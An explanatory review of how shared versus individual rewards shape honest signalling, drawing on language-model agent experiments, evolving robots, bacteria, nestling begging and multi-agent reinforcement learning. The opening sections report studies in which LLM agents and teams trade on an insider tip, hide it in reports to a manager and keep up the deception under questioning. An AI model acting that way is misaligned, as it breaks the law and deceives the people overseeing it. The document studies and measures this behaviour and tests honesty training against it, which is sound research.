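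Onyame and colleagues compared a single agent that did everything with a team in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the decision and wrote the report. They used seven older open-weight models, four sets of instructions ranging from "ethical" to "ruthless", and five kinds of pressure, such as the threat that the firm would close. They ran every combination 100 times, for 14,000 runs each with single agents and teams. Another language model classified the results, and a person who checked 700 runs agreed with all of its judgements.

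| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Concealed the tip in the report, among runs with such a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Traded, concealed the tip and kept up the deception when questioned | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams deceived the manager about twice as often as single agents did, mainly because they made about twice as many illegal trades. After such a trade, single agents hid the reason almost as often as teams did. The difference was greatest when the firm's survival was at stake and the agents had instructions to behave ethically. Under those conditions, single agents kept up a deception in 9% of runs and teams in 80%.

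Onyame and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same scenario and changed only how the agents worked together. Because they did not vary whose payoff the agents received, their result is evidence about interaction, not team reward. Dividing the job may have made the trade seem more acceptable, since the agent that decided received a recommendation from a colleague instead of weighing the tip alone. To isolate the effect of reward, an experimenter would have to train identical teams, some on individual payoffs and some on the team's total, and compare their reports to the same manager. The task still leaves the choice to deceive with the agents, unlike social games in which the rules reward language models for misleading the other side.

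### Bringing outsiders into the reward

Defenders of team reward reply that a designer can widen the team. If the inspector and the seller also received full credit for the buyer's payoff, selling an adjusted machine would bring them a gain of 6 and a loss of 7, so the seller would reveal the fault. However, the weight on the buyer's payoff would have to exceed 6/7. At a weight of one half, the sale would still be worth 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 to them.

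Someone must therefore measure what happens to the buyer, including losses that appear after the sale, and count those effects at nearly full weight in the team's reward. The remedy also doesn't protect anyone the designer forgets to include. For example, the team and the buyer might both gain by misleading an insurer. Nor does the remedy suit real rivals, because two football teams that both earned points for goals at either end would have no reason to defend.

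Another option is to reward the team for telling outsiders the truth, or penalise it for false claims. A false claim about a faulty machine gains the team 6, so the expected penalty must exceed 6. If an auditor catches one false claim in three, the penalty for each one caught must exceed 18. The auditor also needs a reliable source of information that the team doesn't control.

The wording of the rule also matters. Suppose it punishes only claims the speaker knew to be false, and the inspector can make the adjustment. The inspector could then fix the machine for a day and tell the seller it was sound. The seller would repeat this in good faith, and the team would escape the penalty because the inspector had deceived the seller. A rule that covers all false claims, or also holds the inspector responsible, removes this incentive.

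For human teams, Leib, a co-author of the meta-analysis, suggests drawing attention to the harm that lies cause, because groups are more honest when they believe that lying hurts others. Another option, based on Weisel and Shalvi's results, is to give one member no stake in the lie. When player B received fixed pay, the cost to the experimenters fell from €8.56 to €2.80 per round. It would have been €1.16 if both players had been honest and shared the payoff. Fixed pay is harder to apply to a reinforcement learner, since an agent that receives the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from. It would need a separate reward, for instance for accurate reports.

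Onyame and colleagues trained the models for honesty without rewards, using general examples of disclosing harmful instructions and admitting earlier dishonesty. None of the examples involved insider trading. The share of runs with a deceptive report fell from 62% to 32% for teams and from 32% to 19% for single agents. Most of the improvement came from fewer illegal trades. Teams still traded on the tip in 37% of runs, and when they did, they concealed it about six times in seven.

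In a further stage of a method called PACT, each model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for every next word towards those of a small honesty-trained model. Deception that lasted through questioning fell from 30% to 15% of team runs. In a test with one of the models, nearly doubling the number of ordinary honesty examples instead of adding this stage reduced such deception by only one or two percentage points. But under threat of closure and with ruthless instructions, PACT-trained teams still kept up a deception in 37% of runs.

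These results show that honesty training can carry over to a new situation and to teams. Onyame and colleagues did not then train the models on the firm's profits, so the experiment does not show whether the honesty would last once lying to the manager earned the team a reward.

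## Evidence from evolving robots and bacteria

Robots that begin with random behaviour offer a clean test of how reward shapes signals, unlike people, who already have a conscience, and language models, which are already shaped by their training. An experimenter can set many robot populations the same task, change only how closely the robots are related or whether selection compares individuals or groups, and see which signals evolve.

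Earlier simulations suggested, but did not establish, that kinship helps communication evolve. Mitri (2009) reviews three of them in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*. In two, offspring lived next to their parents, so agents mostly communicated with relatives, but living close together could have helped communication for other reasons. In the third, signals improved as agents communicated more with their siblings, but the researchers reported no statistical analysis.

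### Ten robots and room for eight

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots, modelled in detail on a real machine. Each robot drove on two tracks, had a camera that saw in all directions, and could light up a blue ring around its body. The arena was three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the disc of paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Each colony had ten one-minute trials.

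Producing blue light did not itself lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could, because only eight of the ten robots fitted around it and they sometimes pushed one another away. A robot could therefore benefit from not revealing food it had found.

A small network controlled each robot. Its ten inputs registered food, poison, and red and blue light in each of four directions. They connected directly to three outputs, two for the tracks and one for the robot's own light. The genome, which was random in the first generation, set the strengths of the 30 connections.

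Each population consisted of 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations. Under individual selection, the parents of the next generation were the 200 highest-scoring robots out of 1,000. Under colony selection, they were all the robots in the 20 highest-scoring colonies, including any poor foragers. The members of a colony were either clones (r = 1) or unrelated (r = 0). Floreano and colleagues ran 20 populations for each of the four combinations, and another 20 for each with the blue lights disabled.

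Colony selection resembles team reward because a robot's genome spreads only if its whole colony does well. Hamilton's rule implies that clones have a common interest even under individual selection.

| Colony members | Selection | Foraging with lights disabled | Effect of working lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Best | Improvement |
| Clones | Individual | Intermediate | Improvement |
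| Unrelated | Colony | Worst | Improvement |
| Unrelated | Individual | Intermediate | Decline |

Robots with clonal colonies, colony selection or both did 7.1% to 16.7% better with lights than without them, according to Mitri, while robots with neither did 4.7% worse. Either condition was therefore enough for useful signals to evolve. The shared-payoff view predicts this result, which the researchers obtained by changing the family structure and the selection rule while keeping the task the same.

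### Why team selection bred poor foragers

The robots in the third column of the table could not signal, so honesty cannot explain the differences there. Floreano and colleagues attribute them to the efficiency of selection. If robots' scores depend only on their genomes and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, the best fifth of robots score about 1.4 units above average. The average score of ten unrelated robots varies less, with a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.32 units, so the members of the best fifth of colonies score only about 0.44 units above average. Colony selection among unrelated robots therefore raises foraging skill less than a third as fast as individual selection.

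Clones avoid this problem because a colony of ten clones tests one genome ten times. The colony's average score measures that genome's quality better than the score of a single robot, which may have started next to the food. That would explain why clones under colony selection foraged best.

Selecting whole colonies favored honest signaling among unrelated robots, but it was a poor way to identify which robots could forage. This weakness is the evolutionary counterpart of the credit problem in large teams.

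### A worse code that colonies could not leave

Among clones under colony selection, robots evolved to light up near the food in 12 populations and near the poison in eight. Robots approached blue light in all 12 populations that marked the food, and avoided it in seven of the eight that marked the poison. The populations that marked food scored about 32% higher (259.6 points against 197.0), although marking poison can in principle guide others equally well. Floreano and colleagues suggest that marking food worked better because a robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds, and because its blue light remains visible when the robots around the food block the red glow.

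None of the eight populations switched to the better code in the last 200 generations. Robots that avoid blue light would drive one another away from the food if they started to mark it, and they would head for the poison if they started to approach blue light while still marking the poison. Even in a colony of clones, where one mutation changes all ten robots, a switch requires the robots to change how they signal and how they respond at the same time. Pawlowitsch's codes with one call for two predators were stable for the same reason.

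Populations in the other two cooperative treatments used the poison code much less. Their robots lit up 18.3% of the time when they detected poison in one treatment and 24.0% in the other, compared with 82.3% among clones under colony selection. Because they relied so little on this code, four of these populations switched to marking food late in the experiment. A strong common interest thus made the signals useful, but it also made a mediocre code harder to replace once all the robots depended on it.

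### Light that gave the food away by accident

In all 20 populations of unrelated robots under individual selection, the robots tended to light up far from the food. Robots in 17 of these populations still approached blue light, although one would expect them to learn to ignore or avoid such lights.

Floreano and colleagues propose that the attraction to blue light evolved first. In early generations, robots switched their lights on and off at random. Once they had evolved to find food and stay there, most of the blue light was near the food. Robots that headed for blue light found food sooner and left more copies. Robots then benefited from lighting up elsewhere, because it kept competitors away from the food.

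Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this account. They first made the lights come on at random half of the time, whatever the robot was doing. From the third generation onwards, blue light was more intense near the food than elsewhere. After the ninth, robots were significantly attracted to the light, which served as a cue, like the carbon dioxide that mosquitoes follow.

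To measure how much the light gave away, they divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked these by the amount of blue light in them. They then recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. If these proportions are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the remaining uncertainty about the direction of the food is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

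This is greatest, at ln 4 or about 1.39, when the food is equally likely to lie in any of the quarters. The index of information is the share of that maximum which the light removes:

I = (ln 4 − H)/ln 4

The index is 0 if the light gives no information about the food's direction and 1 if the food always lies in the quarter with the same brightness rank. If the food is in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the other three 10% of the time, H is 0.94 and the index is 0.32.

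In a second experiment, Mitri and colleagues let how the robots used their lights evolve. The index rose to 0.12 by generation 16, about what it would be if the food were in the brightest quarter just over half the time. By then, robots were crowding around the food, and those that went dark there kept more of it for themselves. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison, and the index had fallen well below its level in the experiment with random lights.

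But it never reached zero, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end. Mitri and colleagues explain that selection for suppressing the light weakens as suppression spreads. When light is a good guide to food, robots follow it strongly, and a robot that lights up at the food gets crowded. As more robots stop lighting up there, light becomes a worse guide and the others respond to it less. A robot that still lights up at the food then loses very little, so selection hardly acts against it, and mutation restores the trait about as fast as selection removes it.

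The evidence for the last steps of this explanation is mixed. Selection against lighting up near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to light, as the explanation requires, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. When the researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth from generation 250 onwards, robots lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%. The light carried no less information, however, because the robots also foraged better, and the larger number of robots at the food offset the drop in how often each one lit up.

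Weak selection also left the robots' behaviour highly varied. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light, although robots approached it on average.

### Concealment or deception

Floreano and colleagues called these robots' behaviour deceptive. Two years later Mitri, who had worked on that experiment, concluded that the robots had not evolved to deceive one another but were concealing information. The second description fits better because the main change was that robots switched off their lights at the food. This withholds information, much as a sender does by using one signal for two states.

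Mitri defines a deceptive signal as one that leaves receivers worse off than if they had not perceived it, and colonies with working lights did worse than colonies without them. She attributes this 4.7% decline to a few robots with extreme reactions. Of 200,000 robots in the last generations, 97.7% responded moderately to blue light and did about as well as the best. The other 2.3% rushed towards it or fled from it and scored an average of 0.01, compared with 0.29 for the best responders.

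Such robots are too rare to explain the whole decline. If 2.3% of a population scores close to zero, the average falls by a little over 2%, which is about half of the loss. Misleading lights may account for some of the rest, but the harm was small, and the signal posed little risk to most robots because they barely responded to it.

### Five levels of relatedness

Most relatives fall between clones and strangers, so Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) compared relatedness of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1 in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*. They used groups of eight robots with room for six at the food, selected the best individuals throughout, and ran 30 populations at each level for 500 generations.

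The intermediate values of r came from groups that mixed clones with outsiders. In a group with seven copies of one genome and one outsider, 42 of the 56 ways to choose a signaller and a receiver give two clones, so r = 42/56 = 0.75. With six copies and two different outsiders, r = 30/56, or about 0.54. The robots could not tell clones from outsiders, so a signal reached both alike.

The reliability index R in this experiment uses the same formula as the index of information but excludes moments when a robot could see no blue light, so it measures how good a guide the light is when a robot can see it. Performance rose with reliability (a correlation of 0.84). Reliability rose with relatedness (0.58), which means that relatedness accounts for about a third of the variation in reliability among populations. Much of the rest must be due to chance in how each population evolved, since the task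 and the selection rule were the same for all.

Mitri and colleagues tested whether relatedness improved foraging through the signals or in some other way, as it had in the first experiment when the lights were off. They evolved robots that could not see blue light, so the robots' lights could still evolve but could not influence other robots. Among these robots, performance had no significant correlation with relatedness (0.12), compared with 0.64 among robots that could see the light. The benefit of relatedness in this task therefore came through the signals.

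At a relatedness of 0, robots that could see the light did worse than blind ones, and their lights were less reliable. Mitri and colleagues point out that the blind robots' lights still marked the food by accident, because there was no selection against them. That explains the difference in reliability but not in performance, since blind robots couldn't use the light. Seeing the light must have done some harm, which agrees with the decline in the earlier experiment.

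Performance rose significantly up to a relatedness of 0.75 and was no better at 1. A few outsiders in a group therefore did not make the signals less useful, but a modest overlap of interests was not enough for the full benefit, even though the signal was only a lamp turned on or off. Cheap-talk models suggest that such crude signals need little common interest to be completely honest. However, the models assume that an agent finds its best reply exactly, whereas these populations had to reach a good code through mutation and selection among individuals that were always competing for space.

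The index measures information rather than honesty, so a light that always appeared in the direction opposite to the food would also score 1. The separate correlation with performance shows that receivers gained from the information.

### Counting signals is a poor substitute

Biologists can rarely see what an animal perceives, so many studies count how often it signals and use the count to measure reliability. In the robots, the total amount of light was not significantly correlated with relatedness (correlation 0.1). Populations that emitted more light performed better among clones (0.88) and worse among unrelated robots (−0.49), with no significant correlation at the three intermediate levels of relatedness. Reliability was positively correlated with performance at every level of relatedness above 0.

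Counting signals is a poor way to measure reliability because it ignores where the robot was when it lit up. Related robots signalled more near the food and less near the poison and elsewhere, so the total changed little. Mitri and colleagues note that barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, while ground squirrels call more when their relatives are near. Biologists have taken both as signs of reliability, although the frequency of signalling changes in opposite directions.

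Signaling frequency became a better guide to honesty when each moment of light slightly lowered a robot's score. It then correlated positively with performance at the three highest levels of relatedness but negatively at the two lowest, so even with the penalty it was not a general measure of honesty.

### Bacteria that signal less to strangers

Bacteria face a similar problem, but with real genes and natural mutations. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cells release small signal molecules. When these build up, the cells make more of them and also release enzymes that break down protein into food. Biologists call this quorum sensing, because the concentration of the signal indicates how many other cells are nearby. Making the enzymes takes resources, but all nearby cells share the food.

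In *Conflict of interest and signal interference*, Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015) grew the bacteria from a single clone in a medium whose main food was protein. They divided each population among ten tubes and founded each tube with one, two or ten cell lines. With two founders in equal numbers, about half of a cell's companions are from its own line, and with ten founders about a tenth. After a day's growth, they pooled the tubes and picked new founders from the mixture, so tubes that had grown well supplied more of them. They repeated this 20 times, for about 120 generations, with five populations in each treatment.

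Signalling broke down when relatedness was low. Populations with ten founders per tube ended with less activity in the gene that makes the signal, less enzyme and poorer growth than their ancestor. Populations with one founder per tube ended higher than the ancestor on all three measures, and those with two did not change significantly.

The rise in signalling at high relatedness counts against an explanation based on population size alone. Founding tubes with more lines also makes the population effectively larger, which makes selection more efficient. If signalling had been declining everywhere and just disappeared faster with ten founders, it would not have increased with one.

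### The part played by cheats

A cell that doesn't make the enzymes can live off those its neighbours make. When Popat and colleagues mixed ordinary cells with a mutant that neither signalled nor responded, and that made up 5% of the mixture at the start, the mutant multiplied faster than the ordinary cells. Such a mutant does well at the others' expense in a tube founded by ten lines, but in a tube founded by one line it has no other cells to exploit, grows badly, and seldom supplies founders for the next round. The populations with low relatedness also varied more in growth and signal production, as expected from a mixture of cooperators and cheats.

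Theorists had predicted a more manipulative kind of cheat, a cell that releases extra signal but responds little itself, coercing its neighbours into making more enzyme. Signalling would then be strongest at intermediate relatedness. This strategy would have worked, because the silent mutant gained a bigger advantage when the researchers added synthetic signal to the mixture, but it did not evolve. Signal production and the response to the signal both fell steadily as relatedness fell.

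Popat and colleagues suggest that the cell's regulation makes it hard to combine high signal output with a weak response. Taking up the signal makes a cell produce more of it, so a mutant that responds less also tends to signal less. Their experiment tested only three levels of relatedness, however, and could have missed a narrow peak between them.

The genetic evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence. Among 45 sequenced isolates, mutations in genes known to affect quorum sensing appeared only in populations with low relatedness. But each of the three mutations appeared in just one population, so the genetic cause of the breakdown varied between populations, and in some it remains unknown.

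### Interference from outside

In a fourth treatment, Popat and colleagues kept relatedness high but added synthetic signal to every tube, so that cells sensed a high cell density whether or not there was one. These populations evolved to produce less signal of their own. They grew better than the control populations when the synthetic signal was present and worse when it was absent.

Popat and colleagues read this as support for the idea that signalling declines when signals become less reliable. Another, simpler reading is that the bacteria adapted by making less signal because the experimenter was supplying some of it. The added amount was always the same, so it raised the signal level without making it random. Enzyme production did not change, which suggests that the bacteria were still responding to the signal. On either reading, close relatives can reduce their signalling without any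 conflict of interest.

A cell that stops signalling and making enzymes is failing to contribute more than it is deceiving other cells. As with the unrelated robots, conflict of interest among the bacteria mainly led to weaker signals and weaker responses, with little sign of elaborate deception.

### Begging chicks

Animals with larger brains are harder to breed for hundreds of generations, so biologists compare species instead. *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds*, by Caro, West and Griffin, examined begging by nestlings in 60 species. It treated begging as honest to the extent that chicks in greater need begged more. According to Oxford University's *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings* (2016), the data came from 108 studies, and the most honest species tended to be long-lived seabirds that keep one mate, such as albatrosses. Blackbirds and great tits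 were among the least honest.

Caro and colleagues found that chicks were less honest when they had nestmates, when their parents were likely to breed again, and when their parents were likely to die or change partners. The last finding is the evidence that relatedness matters. If a parent finds a new mate, any later chicks will be only half-siblings of the present ones, so the present chicks have less reason to leave food for them.

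*No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals* (Bebbington and Kingma, 2017) disputes that interpretation. Bebbington and Kingma argue that when parents separate, both go on to breed, so a chick gets two sets of half-siblings, which together are worth as much to it as one set of full siblings. When they left out divorce and used only the chance that both parents would survive, the link with honesty disappeared. They also found that pairs likely to stay together have smaller broods, so the original pattern might reflect competition in the nest.

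Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness*, reply that the argument counts chicks that would have existed anyway. Suppose a chick begs less and so saves each parent enough to give later young a benefit of B. If the parents stay together, full siblings receive 2B, which is worth 2B × 0.5 = B to the chick. If the parents separate, half-siblings receive the same 2B, which is worth 2B × 0.25 = 0.5B to the chick. The chick saves the same total amount in both cases, even though separation produces two new families. Levin and colleagues add that the original analysis had already allowed for brood size.

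They are right about the arithmetic, so divorce should weaken a chick's reason to be honest. But Bebbington and Kingma's reanalysis is still hard to reconcile with this argument. A parent's death also turns future siblings into half-siblings, yet death alone predicted nothing. Divorce made up about half of the original measure, so omitting it would make a real effect harder to detect, but the remaining estimate was close to zero.

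Unlike an experiment, a comparison between species also can't hold the environment fixed. *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* reports that chicks in worse condition were more likely to beg in species that usually rear the whole brood, so the food supply may affect both how many chicks survive and what their begging indicates. Both sides accept that rivalry in the nest reduces honesty, and the bird data support this better than they support the claim that kinship restores it.

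### How far the results reach

Winfield lists several weaknesses of robots as models of living things in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024). The experimenter chooses which robots breed, the surroundings are much simpler than an animal's, and behaviour that evolves in simulation may fail in a real machine. Floreano and colleagues did not have this last problem, because physical robots given the evolved genomes behaved the same way. The experimenter's control over breeding is less of a drawback for a question about artificial agents, whose trainers also choose what to score. The bacteria experiments, which were not simulations, gave the same main result.

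The small size of the networks is a more serious restriction. With 30 connections and no memory beyond a fading trace of food or poison, a robot could not recognise another robot, remember that it had misled others, or punish it. Reputation and penalties for lying therefore could not evolve, although the case for individual reward largely rests on them. The fourth treatment shows what individual selection does to agents that cannot recognise each other or remember past behaviour, not what it does to selfish agents in general.

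The experiments also tested only one kind of conflict of interest. The robots competed for space at a single food source, which had room for all but two of them in both group sizes. Even unrelated robots might signal reliably if there were room for everyone, because a robot would lose little by marking the food. If there were room for only two or three, signals might disappear even among quite close relatives. None of these experiments varied the space, so the levels of relatedness at which the signals worked well apply to this arena and should not be used as thresholds elsewhere.

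Signalling with a lamp also made it easier for the robots to withhold information than to deceive. A robot could stay silent by turning off its lamp, but to mislead others it had to shine the lamp away from the food, where it got nothing to eat. An agent that can describe a location in words can mislead others without leaving the food, so the balance between silence and deception could be quite different for such agents.

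No rival colony shared the arena, so only a robot's own colony could see its signals. Even the clones, whose signals were so useful to one another, had no outsiders to mislead.

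## Evidence from reinforcement learning: failure to learn or learned silence

Unrelated robots under individual selection evolved to turn off their lights near food. Neural networks that learn from their own reward also often fail to communicate, sending the same symbol whatever they observe, even when sending messages carries no penalty. Both agents might benefit from a shared code but never find one, or one agent may have learned that it gets more reward when the other knows less. The messages look the same in both cases, but better training would fix only the failure to find a code, because an agent that benefits from withholding information would just get better at withholding it.

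### Bargaining over fruit

The claim that selfish agents can't use cheap talk rests largely on *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, in which Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues trained pairs of networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had private values for the items, from 0 to 10 points per item. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The limit varied at random between four and ten turns, so that neither agent could count on making the last offer.

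The experimenters could open two channels. One showed each agent the other's proposals, which were binding because they took effect once accepted. The other carried cheap talk, in strings of up to six symbols from a set of 11 that initially had no meaning. When only the cheap-talk channel was open, agents had to accept or refuse offers they couldn't see.

Selfish agents earned their own points, while prosocial agents each earned the pair's total. Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a separate network that predicted the agents' private values from their messages. Guessing without the messages would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the probe's accuracy and the joint reward, averaged over 20 training runs, as a fraction of the best possible total.

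| | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reward, no channel | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Joint reward, cheap talk only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Joint reward, cheap talk and visible proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Probe accuracy, first mover's values | 21% | 26% |
| Probe accuracy, second mover's values | 25% | 81% |

Selfish pairs gained nothing from cheap talk and mostly repeated a single symbol. In prosocial pairs, the second mover reported its values and the first mover compared them with its own.

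The prosocial pairs' gain in reward was small because they could do well without talking. If one agent takes every item it values above 5 and leaves the rest, the items it takes are worth 8 to it on average, and those it leaves are worth 5 on average to its partner. This rule yields about 93% of the best total. The probe is therefore better evidence of communication than the rise in reward from 0.95 to 0.99.

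Joint reward also doesn't show how unequally the agents divide the pool. If one agent takes everything, the pair still gets about 73% of the best total, close to what selfish pairs scored with cheap talk or no channel. With cheap talk, the selfish agents randomly alternated taking the whole pool.

When selfish agents could see each other's proposals, they bargained, and each got more than half of what it would have earned by taking everything. In one game the pool held five peppers, five cherries and a strawberry, worth 8, 7 and 1 points apiece to agent A and 8, 3 and 2 to agent B. B first asked for four peppers and two cherries, and later lowered its request to four peppers and one cherry. This split gave A 37 points and B 35, a combined 72 out of a possible 77. Selfish agents could therefore learn to use a channel if its messages had a fixed meaning and were binding on the sender.

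### Why a useful channel may stay unused

Cao and colleagues suggested two possible explanations, both concerning incentives. The selfish agents' interests may have differed too much for cheap talk to work, as in the Crawford–Sobel game. The agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't punish a partner whose messages didn't match its proposals.

Learning itself may also fail, because neither agent gains if it alone stops babbling. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) credits this explanation to Eccles and colleagues, who in 2019 described the failure as a problem of joint exploration. Their remedy biases training towards messages that depend on what the sender sees and actions that depend on what the receiver hears. Simultaneous learning makes the problem harder because, as Garrido-Merchán notes, an agent can treat the others as part of its environment only while their behaviour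 stays fixed.

Agents with a shared reward can also fail to use a cheap-talk channel. Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten partners, some selfish and some prosocial. In eight arrangements, this agent was prosocial and cheap talk was the only channel. The agents used it to pass on information in only one of these, where they couldn't tell which partner they were facing. Cao and colleagues suspect that agents with name tags could recognise prosocial partners without messages and so ignored the symbols. Even in the successful arrangement, different pairs used the symbols differently.

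Failure to learn is therefore a real possibility, and a constant symbol from a selfish agent isn't enough to show that it prefers silence.

### Targets on a circle

Noukhovitch and colleagues designed a game in which they could set the conflict of interest exactly. The sender sees its own target, a random point on a circle, and sends one symbol. The receiver's target is b degrees further around the circle, but the receiver sees only the symbol. The receiver then picks a point, and each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. At b = 0 the two agents have the same target. At b = 180 their losses always add up to 180, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

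If the symbol carries no information, the receiver's choice is on average 90 degrees from each target. A loss below 90 for either agent therefore shows that the symbol conveyed information, and both agents benefit from the channel only if both losses are below 90.

The researchers trained the two networks separately, each on its own loss, at seven values of b from 0 to 180 degrees. The agents learned to communicate without a shared reward or any special encouragement to do so. Their combined loss rose with b, and at about 120 degrees communication became erratic and negligible. These were the best results from 100 combinations of training settings at each value of b, so they show what selfish agents can learn, and typical results may be worse.

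A breakdown near this point makes sense. A receiver that knows the sender's target exactly will go to its own target, which is b degrees from the sender's. The sender prefers this to silence only if b is below 90 degrees. The experiment tested 90 and 120 degrees but nothing in between, so communication could have started to fail anywhere in that range.

The agents' rules generally kept changing even after their losses had levelled off. The Crawford–Sobel condition helps to explain this. It applies here because the receiver's best response to an interval is again the middle of it, shifted by the bias. In a stable code on a line, each interval is wider than the one before it by four times the bias. This pattern can't continue all the way round a circle, because the first interval follows the last and would have to be wider than it. A biased sender and its receiver therefore can't settle on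 a code made of intervals, although they can keep exchanging information while the code shifts.

### When the receiver learns too much

In another version, Noukhovitch and colleagues let the sender transmit a number instead of a symbol. The sender drew the number from a bell curve whose centre and width it learned. Communication improved, as measured by the agents' combined losses. But in the best runs with targets 120 and 150 degrees apart, the receiver ended up close to its own target and the sender lost about 120 and 150 degrees respectively, more than the 90 it would have lost by sending nothing useful.

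Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation by the receiver, because it was extracting information that the sender would have done better to hide. The sender could have protected itself by making its numbers more random, but it hadn't learned to. When the researchers had the sender's network set the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself, most of the one-sided results disappeared. A small adjustment on a logarithmic scale multiplies the spread, which probably made it easier for the sender to add noise. The sender had been open because it had failed to learn to hide information, and better training made it less open.

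With the change, the agents divided their losses roughly equally, even at 120 degrees. The level of conflict at which communication fails therefore depends on the channel and the learning method as well as the agents' interests.

Measures designed for cooperative agents miss this kind of exploitation. The table shows three possible outcomes at 120 degrees.

| Outcome | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
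|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information passes | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 |
| Receiver goes to its own target | 0 | 120 | 120 | 14,400 |
| Receiver stops halfway between the targets | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |

Neither the sum of losses nor causal influence can distinguish between the last two outcomes. Causal influence measures how much a change in the message would change the receiver's action, and the receiver follows the message equally closely in both.

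Noukhovitch and colleagues propose using the sum of squares to choose between training runs because it favours an even division. But the exploited sender's outcome still scores better than silence on this measure, and they warn that it is only a rough guide. Comparing each agent's loss with what it would lose in silence is more reliable.

### The bargaining game again

Noukhovitch and colleagues also repeated the fruit experiment with selfish agents. When the agents could see each other's proposals, the results largely matched the originals. With no channel, one agent again took nearly everything, but it was now the first mover, not the second. The cheap-talk result did not reproduce. The original agents had earned similar amounts on average, though the amounts varied widely, while the new agents behaved as if they had no channel, and the first mover dominated. Several weeks of investigation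 with the original researchers' help did not remove the discrepancy.

The original paper also tested a version where agents always had the full ten turns. In that version, selfish pairs scored 0.74 with cheap talk and only 0.23 with no channel. A channel that carried no information shouldn't make so much difference, so either the messages were informative in that version or the outcome depended on details of training unrelated to information.

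To find out whether the agents had failed to learn to communicate or had learned not to, Noukhovitch and colleagues gave them a trivial code. For each of the three kinds of fruit, an agent chose whether to show or hide the number in its proposal, so it could reveal everything with three yes-or-no choices. The second mover seemed to be trying to communicate, but the first mover learned to hide its whole proposal.

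The rules gave the first mover a reason to hide its proposal. The second mover could accept an offer without seeing it, and because even a poor share was better than running out of turns, it learned to accept whatever it got. The first mover could therefore ask for nearly everything. If the second mover had seen the proposal, it could have refused. In the market for machines, buyers punish a seller who hides a certificate by offering a lower price. The second mover had no similar way to punish hiding, because refusing risked leaving it with nothing.

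The researchers then changed the game to end only when one agent repeated the other's last proposal, so an agent could no longer accept blindly. Both selfish agents did badly without a communication channel. They did better with cheap talk, although their rewards fluctuated and the total stayed low.

The masking experiment is good evidence that the first mover had learned to be silent in the original game. But it let agents only hide their proposals, not misstate them, so it can't show whether the first mover would have lied. Under the new ending, each agent still earned only its own points, but now neither could get a deal without being understood, and a misleading message would only have delayed agreement. This result supports the defenders of individual reward, but it is also what the shared-payoff view predicts when the rules give selfish agents a common interest in being understood.

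### Rewarding influence

A trainer who thinks that agents are missing a useful code can reward them for getting a response. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tests this in two games where agents collect apples for themselves. In Cleanup, someone has to clean a river, and in Harvest, agents share a limited supply of apples. In both, an agent can gain in the short term by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but all do better if all cooperate.

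At each step, every agent sent one symbol to the others. The part of its network that controlled movement learned only from the apples it collected. The part that chose symbols could also earn a reward for influence. Let p(a|m) be the probability that a listener takes action a after message m, and let p(a) be the average probability over all the messages that the sender might have sent. The influence of m on that listener is

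C = Σₐ p(a|m) ln[p(a|m)/p(a)]

and the sender's reward adds this up over all the listeners. Suppose a listener has two options, left and right. It goes left with probability 0.9 after this message and 0.5 on average. The influence is then 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the listener ignores messages, the influence is zero.

In both games, agents with the influence reward learned faster than agents with the same network but no such reward, and for most of training they collected more apples as a group. The comparison agents' messages had almost no connection with what listeners did next. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the symbols on influence alone, with no reward for apples.

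Jaques and colleagues argue that influence of this kind must help the listener. A listener can ignore messages, and its movements are trained only on the apples it collects, so it should respond only when doing so helps it collect more. They found that listeners responded selectively, with influence above its average in fewer than a tenth of steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and random starting points, agents that were influenced more also received more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This suggests that influence helps the listener, but settings that improved learning in general could have raised both influence and reward.

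The main objection is that a sender can influence a listener without being honest. The formula gives 0.37 whether the listener heads towards the apples or away from them. A listener can protect itself by ignoring harmful messages only after it has learned which ones they are, and it may keep responding to a sender that lies occasionally, as capuchins do with false alarms. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their agents met repeatedly, so a liar would have lost influence over time, and that honesty might not survive in one-off encounters.

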